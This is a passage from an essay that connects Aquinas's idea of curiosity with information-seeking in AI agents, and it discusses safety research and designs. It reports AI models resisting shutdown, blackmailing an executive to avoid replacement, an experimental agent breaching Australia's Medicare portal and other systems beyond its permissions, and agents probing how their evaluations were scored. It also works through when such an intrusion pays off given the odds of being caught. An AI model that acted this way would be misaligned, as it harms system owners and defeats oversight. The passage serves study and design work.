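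Having a further goal can thus restrain an inquiry. For the same reason, Aquinas's hound takes the third road without sniffing it, since sniffing couldn't change where it runs. The broader the goal, the weaker the restraint. An agent that has to catch one train needs very few facts. For an agent told to make as much money as possible, almost any fact might improve some decision, so it could go on learning for as long as facts were easy to get.

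The formula also includes only what the agent's goal includes. The agent won't look if it would lose 3 points to gain 2, but it will look if the 3-point loss falls on someone else whom its payoff leaves out.

### Checking without end

The goal of making success as probable as possible removes the restraint. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with this goal that has to make exactly one million paperclips. Even after making a million, it can never be quite sure that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to count again and to build better counting equipment.

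The neighbour who may have diabetes is a simpler case. The agent will still have some doubt however many fallible brothers it asks, so if its goal is certainty, it always gains something from one more question.

An agent with a decision to make can stop seeking information much earlier. Suppose it is 90% sure that the risky option pays 10, which makes that option worth 9 against a safe 6. It could ask for a second opinion that is right 80% of the time. Even if that opinion went against the risky option, the agent would still be 69% sure, and the option would be worth 6.9, which is more than 6. The second opinion can't change the choice, so by itself it has no value. Several opinions together might change it, but the agent would have to weigh that benefit against the time and resources needed to get them all.

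Small differences in the wording of a request can turn one agent into the other. An assistant asked for a figure good enough to plan next year's budget should stop searching once it has one, but an assistant asked to be absolutely certain of the figure would, if it took the request literally, have a reason to consult every source it could reach.

### Tests on language models

These arguments are about ideal agents that calculate. Researchers have looked for instrumental goals in real language models, mostly by testing whether a model acts to keep itself running.

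In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. They concluded that the models had received conflicting orders and that a drive to survive was not needed to explain the result.

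Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported that several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to, in one condition up to 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt. This makes it hard to judge how strong the tendency is in general, but the behaviour can still do harm because users often word instructions carelessly.

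The InstrumentalEval benchmark covers a wider range of behavior, with written scenarios in which a model might avoid shutdown or copy itself. Jakub Hoscilowicz used it in 2026 to test how easily a prompt could shift these tendencies. Qwen3-30B, an open model, showed them in about 82% of scenarios when a short addition to the prompt encouraged them and in about 3% when a different addition discouraged them. Neither figure measures the model's behavior without such additions.

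Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, is more closely related to knowledge. Anthropic gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. In another version, Claude blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Reading the email was part of the model's job, so Aquinas would have found nothing wrong with how it learned of the affair. The model then used a truth in order to sin, which Aquinas distinguishes from curiosity.

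None of these experiments measured whether a model collects more information than its task needs. A direct test would give the model a question it can answer from the files it has been shown, make other files accessible, and count how many of those it opens. The theory of the value of information predicts that an ideal agent would open none of the other files once it was sure of its answer. But if the permitted files don't contain the answer and the others might, the theory predicts that the agent would have a reason to open them, even without permission.

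### The Medicare portal

OpenAI came upon a case of that second kind by accident. In June 2026 it was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. As part of this work, the model was supposed to answer research questions on many subjects from published statistics. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figure, then gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance.

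Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that researchers and academics normally use the portal for aggregated data, and that the model first went there for routine statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks on the site were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had decided to "scale the fence". OpenAI's account mentions only difficulty obtaining the information and actions the company had not authorized.

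The model mostly read material about the website itself. OpenAI lists internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics, technical information about the system and source code, and says the model also wrote files to the server. It found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. But its account of the credentials changed. In its first email notifying the agency, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. The statement of 28 September was the first to list credentials among the things retrieved.

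When the government announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other public bodies appeared to be "entirely normal". But OpenAI later said that its models had also retrieved configuration details and logs from a crime statistics office in New South Wales. According to OpenAI, they had also retrieved material from Victoria's health department that may or may not have been meant for the public, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's timeline puts a failed attempt at the Institute shortly before the breach of the Medicare portal.

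The same timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November, shows how slowly the news travelled. It uses Australian dates, so the breach falls on 19 June, although most reports use the American date of 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
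| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, rate its impact as low, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | They brief advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
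| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and his deputy learn of it, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI therefore waited about four weeks after recording the breach to tell the government, which then took nine days to tell its leader. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report.

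Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, and had learned that it is better to tell them early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

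Kwon's answer about detection matters beyond Australia because an agency that depends on the intruder's owner to report an intrusion has no independent way of knowing how often this happens. OpenAI found the breach only because its agents attacked the technology firm Hugging Face in July, which led it to search its older records. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways.

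### What followed

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, where models now work from stored copies of web pages. It also said it had paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. Kwon told the hearing that alarms now go off during training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about a further incident within 48 hours. The company is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

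The government ordered a rapid review of whether Australia's laws and information-sharing arrangements were fit for incidents of this kind (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Terms of Reference*). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Another is a criminal offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC).

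EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Headlines that announced new duties for AI companies therefore overstated them. The government plans legislation on AI safety for 2027.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics says that the agent broke no current law, but the evidence it gives is too weak to show this. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court will therefore rule on whether the agent broke the law, and the question remains open.

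### What is known about the motive

OpenAI says the model looked through the system "with the objective of trying to find the information it was originally looking for". The government's terms of reference describe the event similarly, as misaligned activity during an internet research task, but they rely on what OpenAI reported. The government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings. No independent body appears to have published a finding about why the model acted as it did.

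That version is plausible, since the theory predicts this behaviour from an agent that lacks an answer. It also suits the company, because an overzealous search for a harmless figure sounds better than a model that explores other people's servers whenever it can. OpenAI changed what it said about credentials, which is a reason to want to see the records themselves, though the change may only show that the review was still going on.

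A model that seeks knowledge as a means can have different ends. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored, which would help them get a high mark. Knowledge of spending on skin medicines would help the Medicare model answer its question. If that model had been looking for scoring information instead, the harmless subject of its task would not be evidence of its aim.

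### Whether a closed file is an unlawful teacher

If OpenAI's version is right, most of Aquinas's list does not apply. Answering the question was the model's assigned work, so it did not neglect a duty in favour of a less useful study. Its inquiry served a purpose that OpenAI had set, which satisfies the secular substitute for a due end. It was also capable of understanding what it found. The remaining item, learning from an unlawful source, seems at first sight to fit the case well.

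Some modern summaries encourage that reading. Catholic Treasury Network, a website that condenses the *Summa* for general readers, says that a curious person may seek knowledge "from unlawful sources, as from demons". A file that one has no permission to open sounds like an unlawful source. But the New Advent translation has "one, by whom it is unlawful to be taught", which means a teacher. The pronoun in the Latin, *ab eo a quo non licet*, can refer to a person or a thing, so the grammar allows either reading.

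In question 95 of the same part, Aquinas gives two reasons why people may not seek knowledge of the future from demons. Whoever calls on a demon enters into a compact with it, and the demon means them harm and may tell them the truth now and then to win their trust. Neither reason applies to the Australian Medicare portal. The model made no compact with the website, and the government does not publish accurate statistics in order to deceive people later. The portal was a lawful source, and the model was free to consult anything published there. Its fault was to go beyond that permission.

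A passage that Aquinas quotes in question 167 further weakens the literal reading. One objection cites Augustine's advice that Christians should take over whatever true things the pagan philosophers said, "as from unjust possessors", and Aquinas does not dispute this advice in his reply. So he was willing to let people learn from teachers who he thought had a poor claim to the truths they taught. Services Australia, by contrast, was entitled to its source code and had good reason to keep it private, which is a matter of the owner's rights rather than the teacher's character.

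Aquinas discusses such rights under justice, and in question 66 he defines theft as secretly taking what belongs to another. The comparison with theft is imperfect, since the agency still had its files after the model read them, but it places the wrong in what the model did to the agency, as an ordinary observer would. His remarks on prying also help, because he asks there whether an inquirer keeps to "the duty of one's position", and a visitor to a statistics website has no position that entitles it to read the site's internal files. However, he had in mind people looking into their neighbours' conduct, and aggregate figures on medicines reveal nobody's conduct.

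Someone could defend the wider reading because this disorder, as Aquinas describes it, needs no further wicked purpose. A farmer who asks a demon when to harvest only wants a good crop, and the model was only looking for a figure. Both had an innocent aim but used a wrong way of learning. Someone could build a rule for machines on this likeness, but it would be a new rule. "Do not read what you have no permission to read" depends on who owns a system and what they allow, while consulting a demon is wrong because of what a demon is, whatever any owner permits.

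### Curiosity, or a fault of the goal

The farmer's case also shows that seeking knowledge only as a means can still be curiosity in Aquinas's sense. People who ask demons about the future usually want the knowledge in order to act on it, and Aquinas still calls this curiosity. The model could therefore have been curious even if, as the theory of instrumental goals suggests, it sought the files only as a means to its answer.

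An innocent aim does not excuse the method either. In his general account of human acts, Aquinas holds that a single defect is enough to make an act bad. If the model were a person, the harmless question about skin medicines would not clear it of wrongdoing.

Still, the charge of curiosity fits poorly once the closed file is not counted as an unlawful teacher. On OpenAI's account, the model's interest in knowledge was proportionate to its task. It looked further because the published pages had not given it what it needed, and idle curiosity would not have given it a reason to be so persistent. Aquinas might even have recognized half of studiousness in that persistence, the keenness to keep going when learning is hard, but the model lacked any restraint on where that keenness led.

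The value of information shows how a goal can produce this result with no taste for knowledge at all. The numbers here are invented, since OpenAI has not said how it scored the task. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the published tables give the model a 40% chance of answering correctly. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the closed files contain the figure. Looking in them raises the chance of a right answer to

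0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

so the look is worth 0.3 points. A refusal from the website changes this only if it makes the look harder or costs the model points. If OpenAI took away 1 point whenever it caught the model behind a barrier, the look would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passed 30%. In June nobody was watching closely enough to notice for weeks.

People usually treat a locked door as a reason to stop, but in this calculation the lock matters only if it makes the goal harder to reach. On this account, the model's fault comes from the goal it served. That goal was not a wicked one, but it included only one good, a correct answer, and left out the agency's right to keep its files closed. A trained model may never calculate this way, but training that rewards answers regardless of how the model reached them will favour the same behaviour.

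The fix depends on why the model searched. If a curiosity reward had sent it into the portal, its designers could lower that reward's weight, β. If the model searched as a means to another goal, there may be no such reward to lower, and removing its interest in novelty would not remove its reason for opening the files. The designers would have to change what counts toward the goal or what the model is allowed to access.

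OpenAI could also check its account of the motive by changing the task, as the firm could with the program that opened medical certificates. It could ask the same model the same question in a closed copy of the web where the figure is on the first public page. If the model reports the figure and stops, the search in June was probably a means to the answer, as the company says. If it still goes on to read the site's source code, "curiosity" becomes a much better word for the search.

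Most tests would not detect the difference, because they record whether a model got the right answer. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued after the breach that tests should focus on the paths agents take rather than on the outcomes (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, The Straits Times, 2026). If the Medicare model had returned the correct figure for skin medicines in Victoria, a test of outcomes would have scored it as fully correct.

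## Designs that tie the search for information to a purpose

A test that followed the steps of an agent's search would need a standard for judging them, and Aquinas's account suggests one. The system should look first for what its task requires, keep to sources that are open to it, search for a purpose beyond the search itself, and recognize questions it cannot settle. Since studiousness includes keenness, the system should also keep looking while a useful answer is within reach. Engineers have proposed several designs that build in some of these requirements, usually for safety or privacy.

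### An assistant with three places to look

Suppose an assistant has to book a doctor's appointment and doesn't know when its user is free. It can ask the user, read a calendar the user has shared with it, or read the user's mailbox without authorization. The benefit of each source is its value of information, in points, and the downside is the time and bother of using it. The numbers are invented.

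| Source | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Read the authorized calendar | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Read the unauthorized mailbox | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The mailbox comes out ahead because it holds the most detail and reading it interrupts nobody. The missing permission appears nowhere in the calculation.

A designer could subtract a penalty for opening the mailbox. A penalty of 0.5 lowers that option's score to 1.9, which is still higher than the 1.5 for asking the user. Asking the user becomes the better choice only if the penalty is above 0.9.

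A strict prohibition has the same effect whatever the numbers are. The assistant asks the user, who says Tuesday afternoon is free. Reading the calendar might still correct the user's memory, but it now adds only 0.05 points, less than the 0.1-point penalty for reading it. The assistant therefore books the appointment without checking the calendar, much as Aquinas's hound takes the third road without sniffing it.

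### Penalty or prohibition

A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty, so the designer has to set the penalty high enough for every case in advance. If the appointment is four times as important, the benefits become 8, 6 and 10 while the costs stay the same. The mailbox then scores 2.4 points higher than the user, and a penalty of 1, which was enough before, is too small. The risk of detection also matters, as in the Medicare calculation. If someone notices only half of all intrusions, a penalty of 1 is too small to protect the mailbox even for the ordinary appointment.

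One way to write a prohibition into an agent's goal is to make a breach so bad that no amount of good could make up for it. Mathematicians call such utilities non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds that safe AI needs them. They can have an awkward consequence for an agent that is never quite certain of anything, because almost any action carries some chance of a breach. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the authorized calendar contains a private email that someone pasted in by mistake. If seeing that email counts as a breach, that tiny chance outweighs everything the calendar could contribute, and the assistant may not open the calendar either.

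The simpler way is to leave the assistant's goal unchanged and block its access to the mailbox, for example by withholding the password. The assistant then doesn't have to judge how bad an intrusion would be. But the mailbox is only as safe as its access controls, and the Medicare portal's controls had a weakness.

### Assistance games: asking what the principal wants

In the appointment example, the assistant already knows what counts as a good booking. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one reward, but at the start only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues set out the idea in 2016.

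The machine keeps a probability for each goal the person might have and updates these probabilities after each thing the person does. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the update depends on how the person would have behaved under each goal, so the machine needs a model of human behaviour. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the earliest appointment or an appointment with her usual doctor. If people who want their usual doctor mention the doctor's name three times as often as people who want the earliest appointment, hearing the name raises the probability that she wants her usual doctor from 1/2 to 3/4.

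*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with training a chatbot on human ratings. Training on ratings rewards single replies that people rate highly, which discourages the chatbot from asking people what they meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants rather than on their feedback, so the machine gains nothing by deceiving them.

Uncertainty about the goal also gives the machine a reason to leave its off-switch alone, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, because a person's decision to stop the machine is evidence about what the person wants. Suppose the assistant is about to cancel a meeting to make room for the appointment. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the user welcoming this, which would be worth 6 points, and 0.4 to the user being upset, which would cost 4. If it goes ahead without asking, it expects

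0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2

If the assistant lets the user stop it, and she always does so when she should, its expected value is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so it does better by keeping her in charge. But the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* also allows for a person who judges her own interests imperfectly. If the user makes the wrong call in a fraction *q* of each kind of case, the expected value falls to 3.6 − 5.2*q*. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, the assistant would do better by ignoring her. The safety of this design therefore depends partly on how reliably the assistant thinks people judge their own interests.

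Researchers have recently applied the idea to language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that decides when to ask. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give, and estimates how good its best action would be after each answer. It asks if

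expected result after the answer − cost of question and answer > expected result of acting now

The drawback is the trouble the exchange causes the user. In one experiment, this trouble grew with the number of words once a message passed a set length.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. A variant that maximized information gain instead was nearly as correct, but it asked the user considerably more questions. So did a rule that kept asking until the model's uncertainty fell below a threshold. On one model, these two methods asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Some of the extra answers were presumably informative without changing what the assistant should do. When the user could correct a wrong reply afterwards, a smaller model using REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections.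 None of the other methods tested on that model adapted in this way.

In a second test, the assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples and about 59% for users in the examples. Asking more questions did not lead to better service. A model that Patel and others had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions, and an assistant that asked at every opportunity did about 6 points worse than REVOIR.

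Ordinary reasoning models had the opposite fault. They asked for less clarification on the ambiguous questions when the researchers set them to reason harder. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether the question was clear. A person who thinks for an hour about an unclear request, when one question would have clarified it, is diligent in a way but hardly studious.

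All the users in these tests were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is fairly good, but real users are often less patient or consistent than a program.

An assistance game does well on Aquinas's test of purpose, at least if the principal's wishes can stand in for the due end. It also guards against wrong priority, because an assistant whose questions must each be worth the trouble of asking is less likely to neglect its task for a less useful inquiry. Asking instead of guessing helps with questions beyond the assistant's capacity. But the game has no separate rule about sources. REVOIR can seek information only by talking to the user, and it counts only the burdens that fall on the user. An assistant that followed the same principle and had access to a mailbox would read it if that served the user, even if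 the mailbox belonged to someone else. Mentee, the agent that lets a mentor explore for it, has a similar gap, since it is only as respectful of other people as its mentor is.

### Active inference: information weighed against preferred outcomes

*Active inference* comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. For an agent that has to choose what to do, the theory gives a score, the *expected free energy*, and the agent prefers the plan π with the lowest score. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) writes it as

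G(π) = −(expected log-probability of preferred outcomes) − (expected information gain)

The designer states the agent's preferences as probabilities, so a preferred outcome has a high probability and adds little to the score. The information gain concerns hidden facts about the world. In the paper's example, a car edges forward to see round an obstacle that may be hiding a pedestrian. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) uses the same two terms to describe how human drivers avoid crashes.

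A driver who peeks round a van has an obvious use for the information, but the formula doesn't require one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) states that information gain is an objective in its own right in active inference.

Suppose the appointment assistant already knows which slot to book. It can book at once, or it can first open a colleague's medical file, which would settle whether he has diabetes. Before looking, it considers that as likely as not, so the file is worth 1 bit. The assistant prefers booking at once to booking a minute later, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and has no preference about what the file says. Its scores are

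Book at once: −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74

Open the file first: −log₂ 0.4 − 1 = 0.32

The assistant chooses the option with the lower score, so it opens the file. If it preferred booking at once by 0.8 to 0.2, booking would score 0.32 and opening the file 1.32, and it would leave the file closed. Gaining 1 bit of information outweighs any preference weaker than two to one. The file has no value for the booking in either case, so an assistant that sought information only as a means would never have opened it.

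The designer can prevent this by leaving the colleague's health out of the assistant's model of the world, because the formula only rewards learning about facts in that model. For a car, it is fairly easy to say which facts belong in the model, but an assistant that answers questions about anything would need a model of almost everything.

A design can also lose its protection against noise when engineers simplify it. Under a simplifying assumption, *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* replaces information gain with the entropy of what the agent expects to see. This may be harmless on a road where the car has a clear view, but elsewhere it would lead the agent to watch the fair coin again. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) rewards disagreement among several learned models instead of computing either quantity directly.

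Another limitation helps explain why the formula includes a bonus for information. According to *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), the standard formula scores fixed sequences of actions and doesn't represent how later actions would depend on what the agent sees. It therefore leaves out plans such as "look, then brake if someone is there." Without such plans, looking can't improve any later choice, so only the bonus gives the agent a reason to look. Planners that search through the possible observations can include these plans, but they need more computation.

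Active inference partly guards against wrong priority, since a strong enough preference for finishing the job holds back the inquiry. It does not give knowledge a due end, because it weighs knowledge against the preferred outcome instead of directing knowledge toward that outcome. In Aquinas's comparison, the two are like captains with no leader over them. Active inference can penalize use of a forbidden source by treating it as an outcome to avoid. Giving that outcome a probability of zero turns the penalty into a prohibition, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but this again rules out any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the source by accident. The full formula steers the agent away from places where its observations would tell it little, but not from conclusions beyond its capacity to draw well.

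### Curiosity combined with control

A designer could also weigh information against the agent's ability to control what happens. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested this using *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's choice of action determines the state it reaches next. If three actions lead reliably to three different states, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent is on ice so slippery that it ends up in a random place whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

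Their agent moved around a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. It started in a corner and had to pass between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. The researchers gave it no task, only a reward for novelty, information gain, empowerment, or information gain and empowerment combined. They ran each version five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

The agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how slippery the ice was, and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting place. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it recognized that it could not control its movements there. It made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone.

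Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the test with an agent that had to learn its own representation of the world from images, and combining the rewards helped less. In further tests, they trained the agent without a task and then gave it one in a new layout. Novelty and information gain prepared it best for predictable worlds, and empowerment prepared it best for random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

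In these random worlds, information gain failed because the agent fixated on walls that moved at random. The theory of knowledge-seeking agents would not predict this, since an ideal information-seeker loses interest in noise. The likely reason is that the image-based agent measured information by comparing the state it had predicted with the state it inferred after looking. When a wall moves at random, those two states differ every time, however well the agent knows the odds. This measure is closer to surprise than to a change in beliefs about how the world works.

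The combined reward resembles a sense of one's own capacity, since it keeps the agent away from places it can't manage. But control is not a due end either. Omohundro's chess robot gathers computers for the control they bring, and an office assistant rewarded for having more options would gain reward from every new password. Rewarding empowerment could therefore make the unauthorized mailbox more attractive to the assistant.

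### Scientist AI: prediction without a goal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but very few means to act and no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into these three parts and argues that an AI needs all of them to escape human control.

The system would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain a body of data, each with a probability. The other would take a question and a proposed answer, and return the probability that the answer is true, averaged over those theories. It would keep no record of earlier questions. The system would also separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". If its data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would record that someone had written this and treat the truth of the claim as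 one possible explanation for why they wrote it.

Orseau's agent acts in whatever way will teach it most. Training for the Scientist AI, by contrast, adjusts only the system's own parameters to explain a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. This rules out rewarding the system for predictions that make themselves come true. If engineers instead kept whichever traffic forecaster proved most accurate in use, they might end up with one whose forecasts cause the jams it predicts.

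Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a mathematical argument. They consider harms that would need many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly declaring a dangerous plan safe. They argue that very few possible predictors would make just those errors, and that training has no reason to favour them. The result is a bound:

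probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If, for example, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The step that separates facts from claims also exists only as a list of requirements. Canada is nevertheless putting 150 million Canadian dollars into the project, and Germany has promised 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

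The Scientist AI is a predictor that only answers questions, so it has no search of its own to misdirect, and wrong priority hardly arises. The design also deals more directly than the others with study beyond one's capacity, because a good predictor gives a middling probability when the evidence is weak, and the surrounding software can withhold an answer. In Aquinas's terms, the Scientist AI is an intellect whose use depends entirely on other people's wills, so whether an inquiry has a due end depends on who asks and why.

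Somebody still has to choose which data to collect, and the data could include private files. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio leads, says that when the larger system has to search or use tools, separate code does that work, with a safety check that engineers can inspect. But the paper's argument does not cover the safety of agents that people build around the predictor, and an agent of that kind would have to decide whether to open the mailbox.

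Experiments raise the same difficulty. In the 2025 plan, the Scientist AI proposes experiments, and it is more likely to propose those that should yield more information about competing theories. By that measure, taking the neighbour's blood still ranks above asking his brother. As safeguards, humans carry out the experiments, and a second copy of the system estimates each proposal's chance of harm and rejects those above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues thus place the restraint in a separate check rather than in the search for knowledge itself. That may work well, but the check has to classify an intrusion as harm.

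### Data minimization: limits on what an agent may read

Privacy law instead starts with the source of the information. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) defines data minimization as limiting the collection of personal information to what is necessary for a specified purpose. The principle appears in the European Union's data protection regulation and in many other laws. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes ways to build it into software. A database can attach a purpose to each record and check that purpose whenever someone requests access. It can also set permissions by role, so that a nurse sees a patient's medication and a receptionist sees only the time of the visit. Aquinas's remark about "the duty of one's position" is close to the idea of setting permissions by role.

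*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing whether agents limit themselves in this way when nobody forces them to, which the experiments on shutdown and blackmail did not do. In one task, an agent booking a ride from the airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, look at a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details. All three give the same answer, and the agent sees a description of each before choosing.

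The researchers wrote 55 such tasks covering 11 kinds of personal information, from health to bank accounts, with invented people and data. They tested five openly available models and counted how often the agent opened the confidential source at any point. Each model had 3,300 completed runs under each condition.

| Condition | Average share of runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
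| No guidance | 30% |
| No guidance, urgent request | 30% |
| No guidance, user unavailable | 45% |
| Instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 28.9% |
| Label on each source saying how intrusive it is | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels together | 15% |

The confidential source offered no better answer in any of these tasks, so an agent that calculated as in the appointment example would avoid it if intrusion carried any penalty. The instruction to protect privacy expressed such a penalty in words, but alone it lowered the average by only about one percentage point. Labels worked better, and combining them with the instruction worked best for every model. The models apparently needed both a way to identify the intrusive source and a reason to avoid it, although the experiment can't show which of these the combination improved.

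The model that looked most careful, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, relied heavily on being able to ask the user. With no guidance, it opened the confidential source in 10% of runs, compared with 45% for Google's Gemma 4, and usually asked the user instead. When the user couldn't reply, its rate rose to 42%, even though the public page was still available. This matters because many people will use such agents to avoid answering questions all day.

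The researchers had made the confidential account available to these agents, so the test measures unnecessary prying rather than the kind of trespass that happened at the Medicare portal. According to Biéchy and colleagues, another 2026 benchmark, ToolPrivBench, studies whether agents turn to tools with more privileges than they need after a simpler tool fails temporarily. AgentDAM, from 2025, tests what web-browsing agents disclose, which is a later step, so an agent could read a whole travel account and still pass if it disclosed none of it.

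Access control stops the agent from reading a source, while guidance leaves the choice to the agent. For a source that the agent never needs, access control looks like the better choice, since even with the best guidance the agent read confidential material in about one run in seven.

Data minimization comes closest to addressing the unlawful source, if that term is read broadly enough to include a file the agent isn't permitted to open. It also curbs some wrong priorities, because an agent that may read only what its task requires has less opportunity to get distracted. It requires a stated purpose, but even a specific purpose may not be good. It doesn't address the limits of the agent's capacity, and an agent that never admits ignorance will guess when the permitted sources contain too little information.

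### A bad purpose or a bad permission

A manager who enjoys knowing which of his staff have been ill could use most of these designs. A system built as an assistance game would learn his wishes accurately and might ask which departments he meant. An active-inference agent would adopt his preferences as its own. If he had access to the medical certificates, a permissions check might let him through unless it also required him to say why he wanted them, and he could lie about that.

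The Scientist AI's guard can restrain the asker by blocking an answer that would probably lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues expected people to try to misuse the system to design weapons or tailor propaganda. They also warned that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next and carrying out the answers. The 2026 argument does not cover deliberate misuse. A guard with its threshold set to block weapons designs would probably not block the manager's request, which harms a few people slightly.

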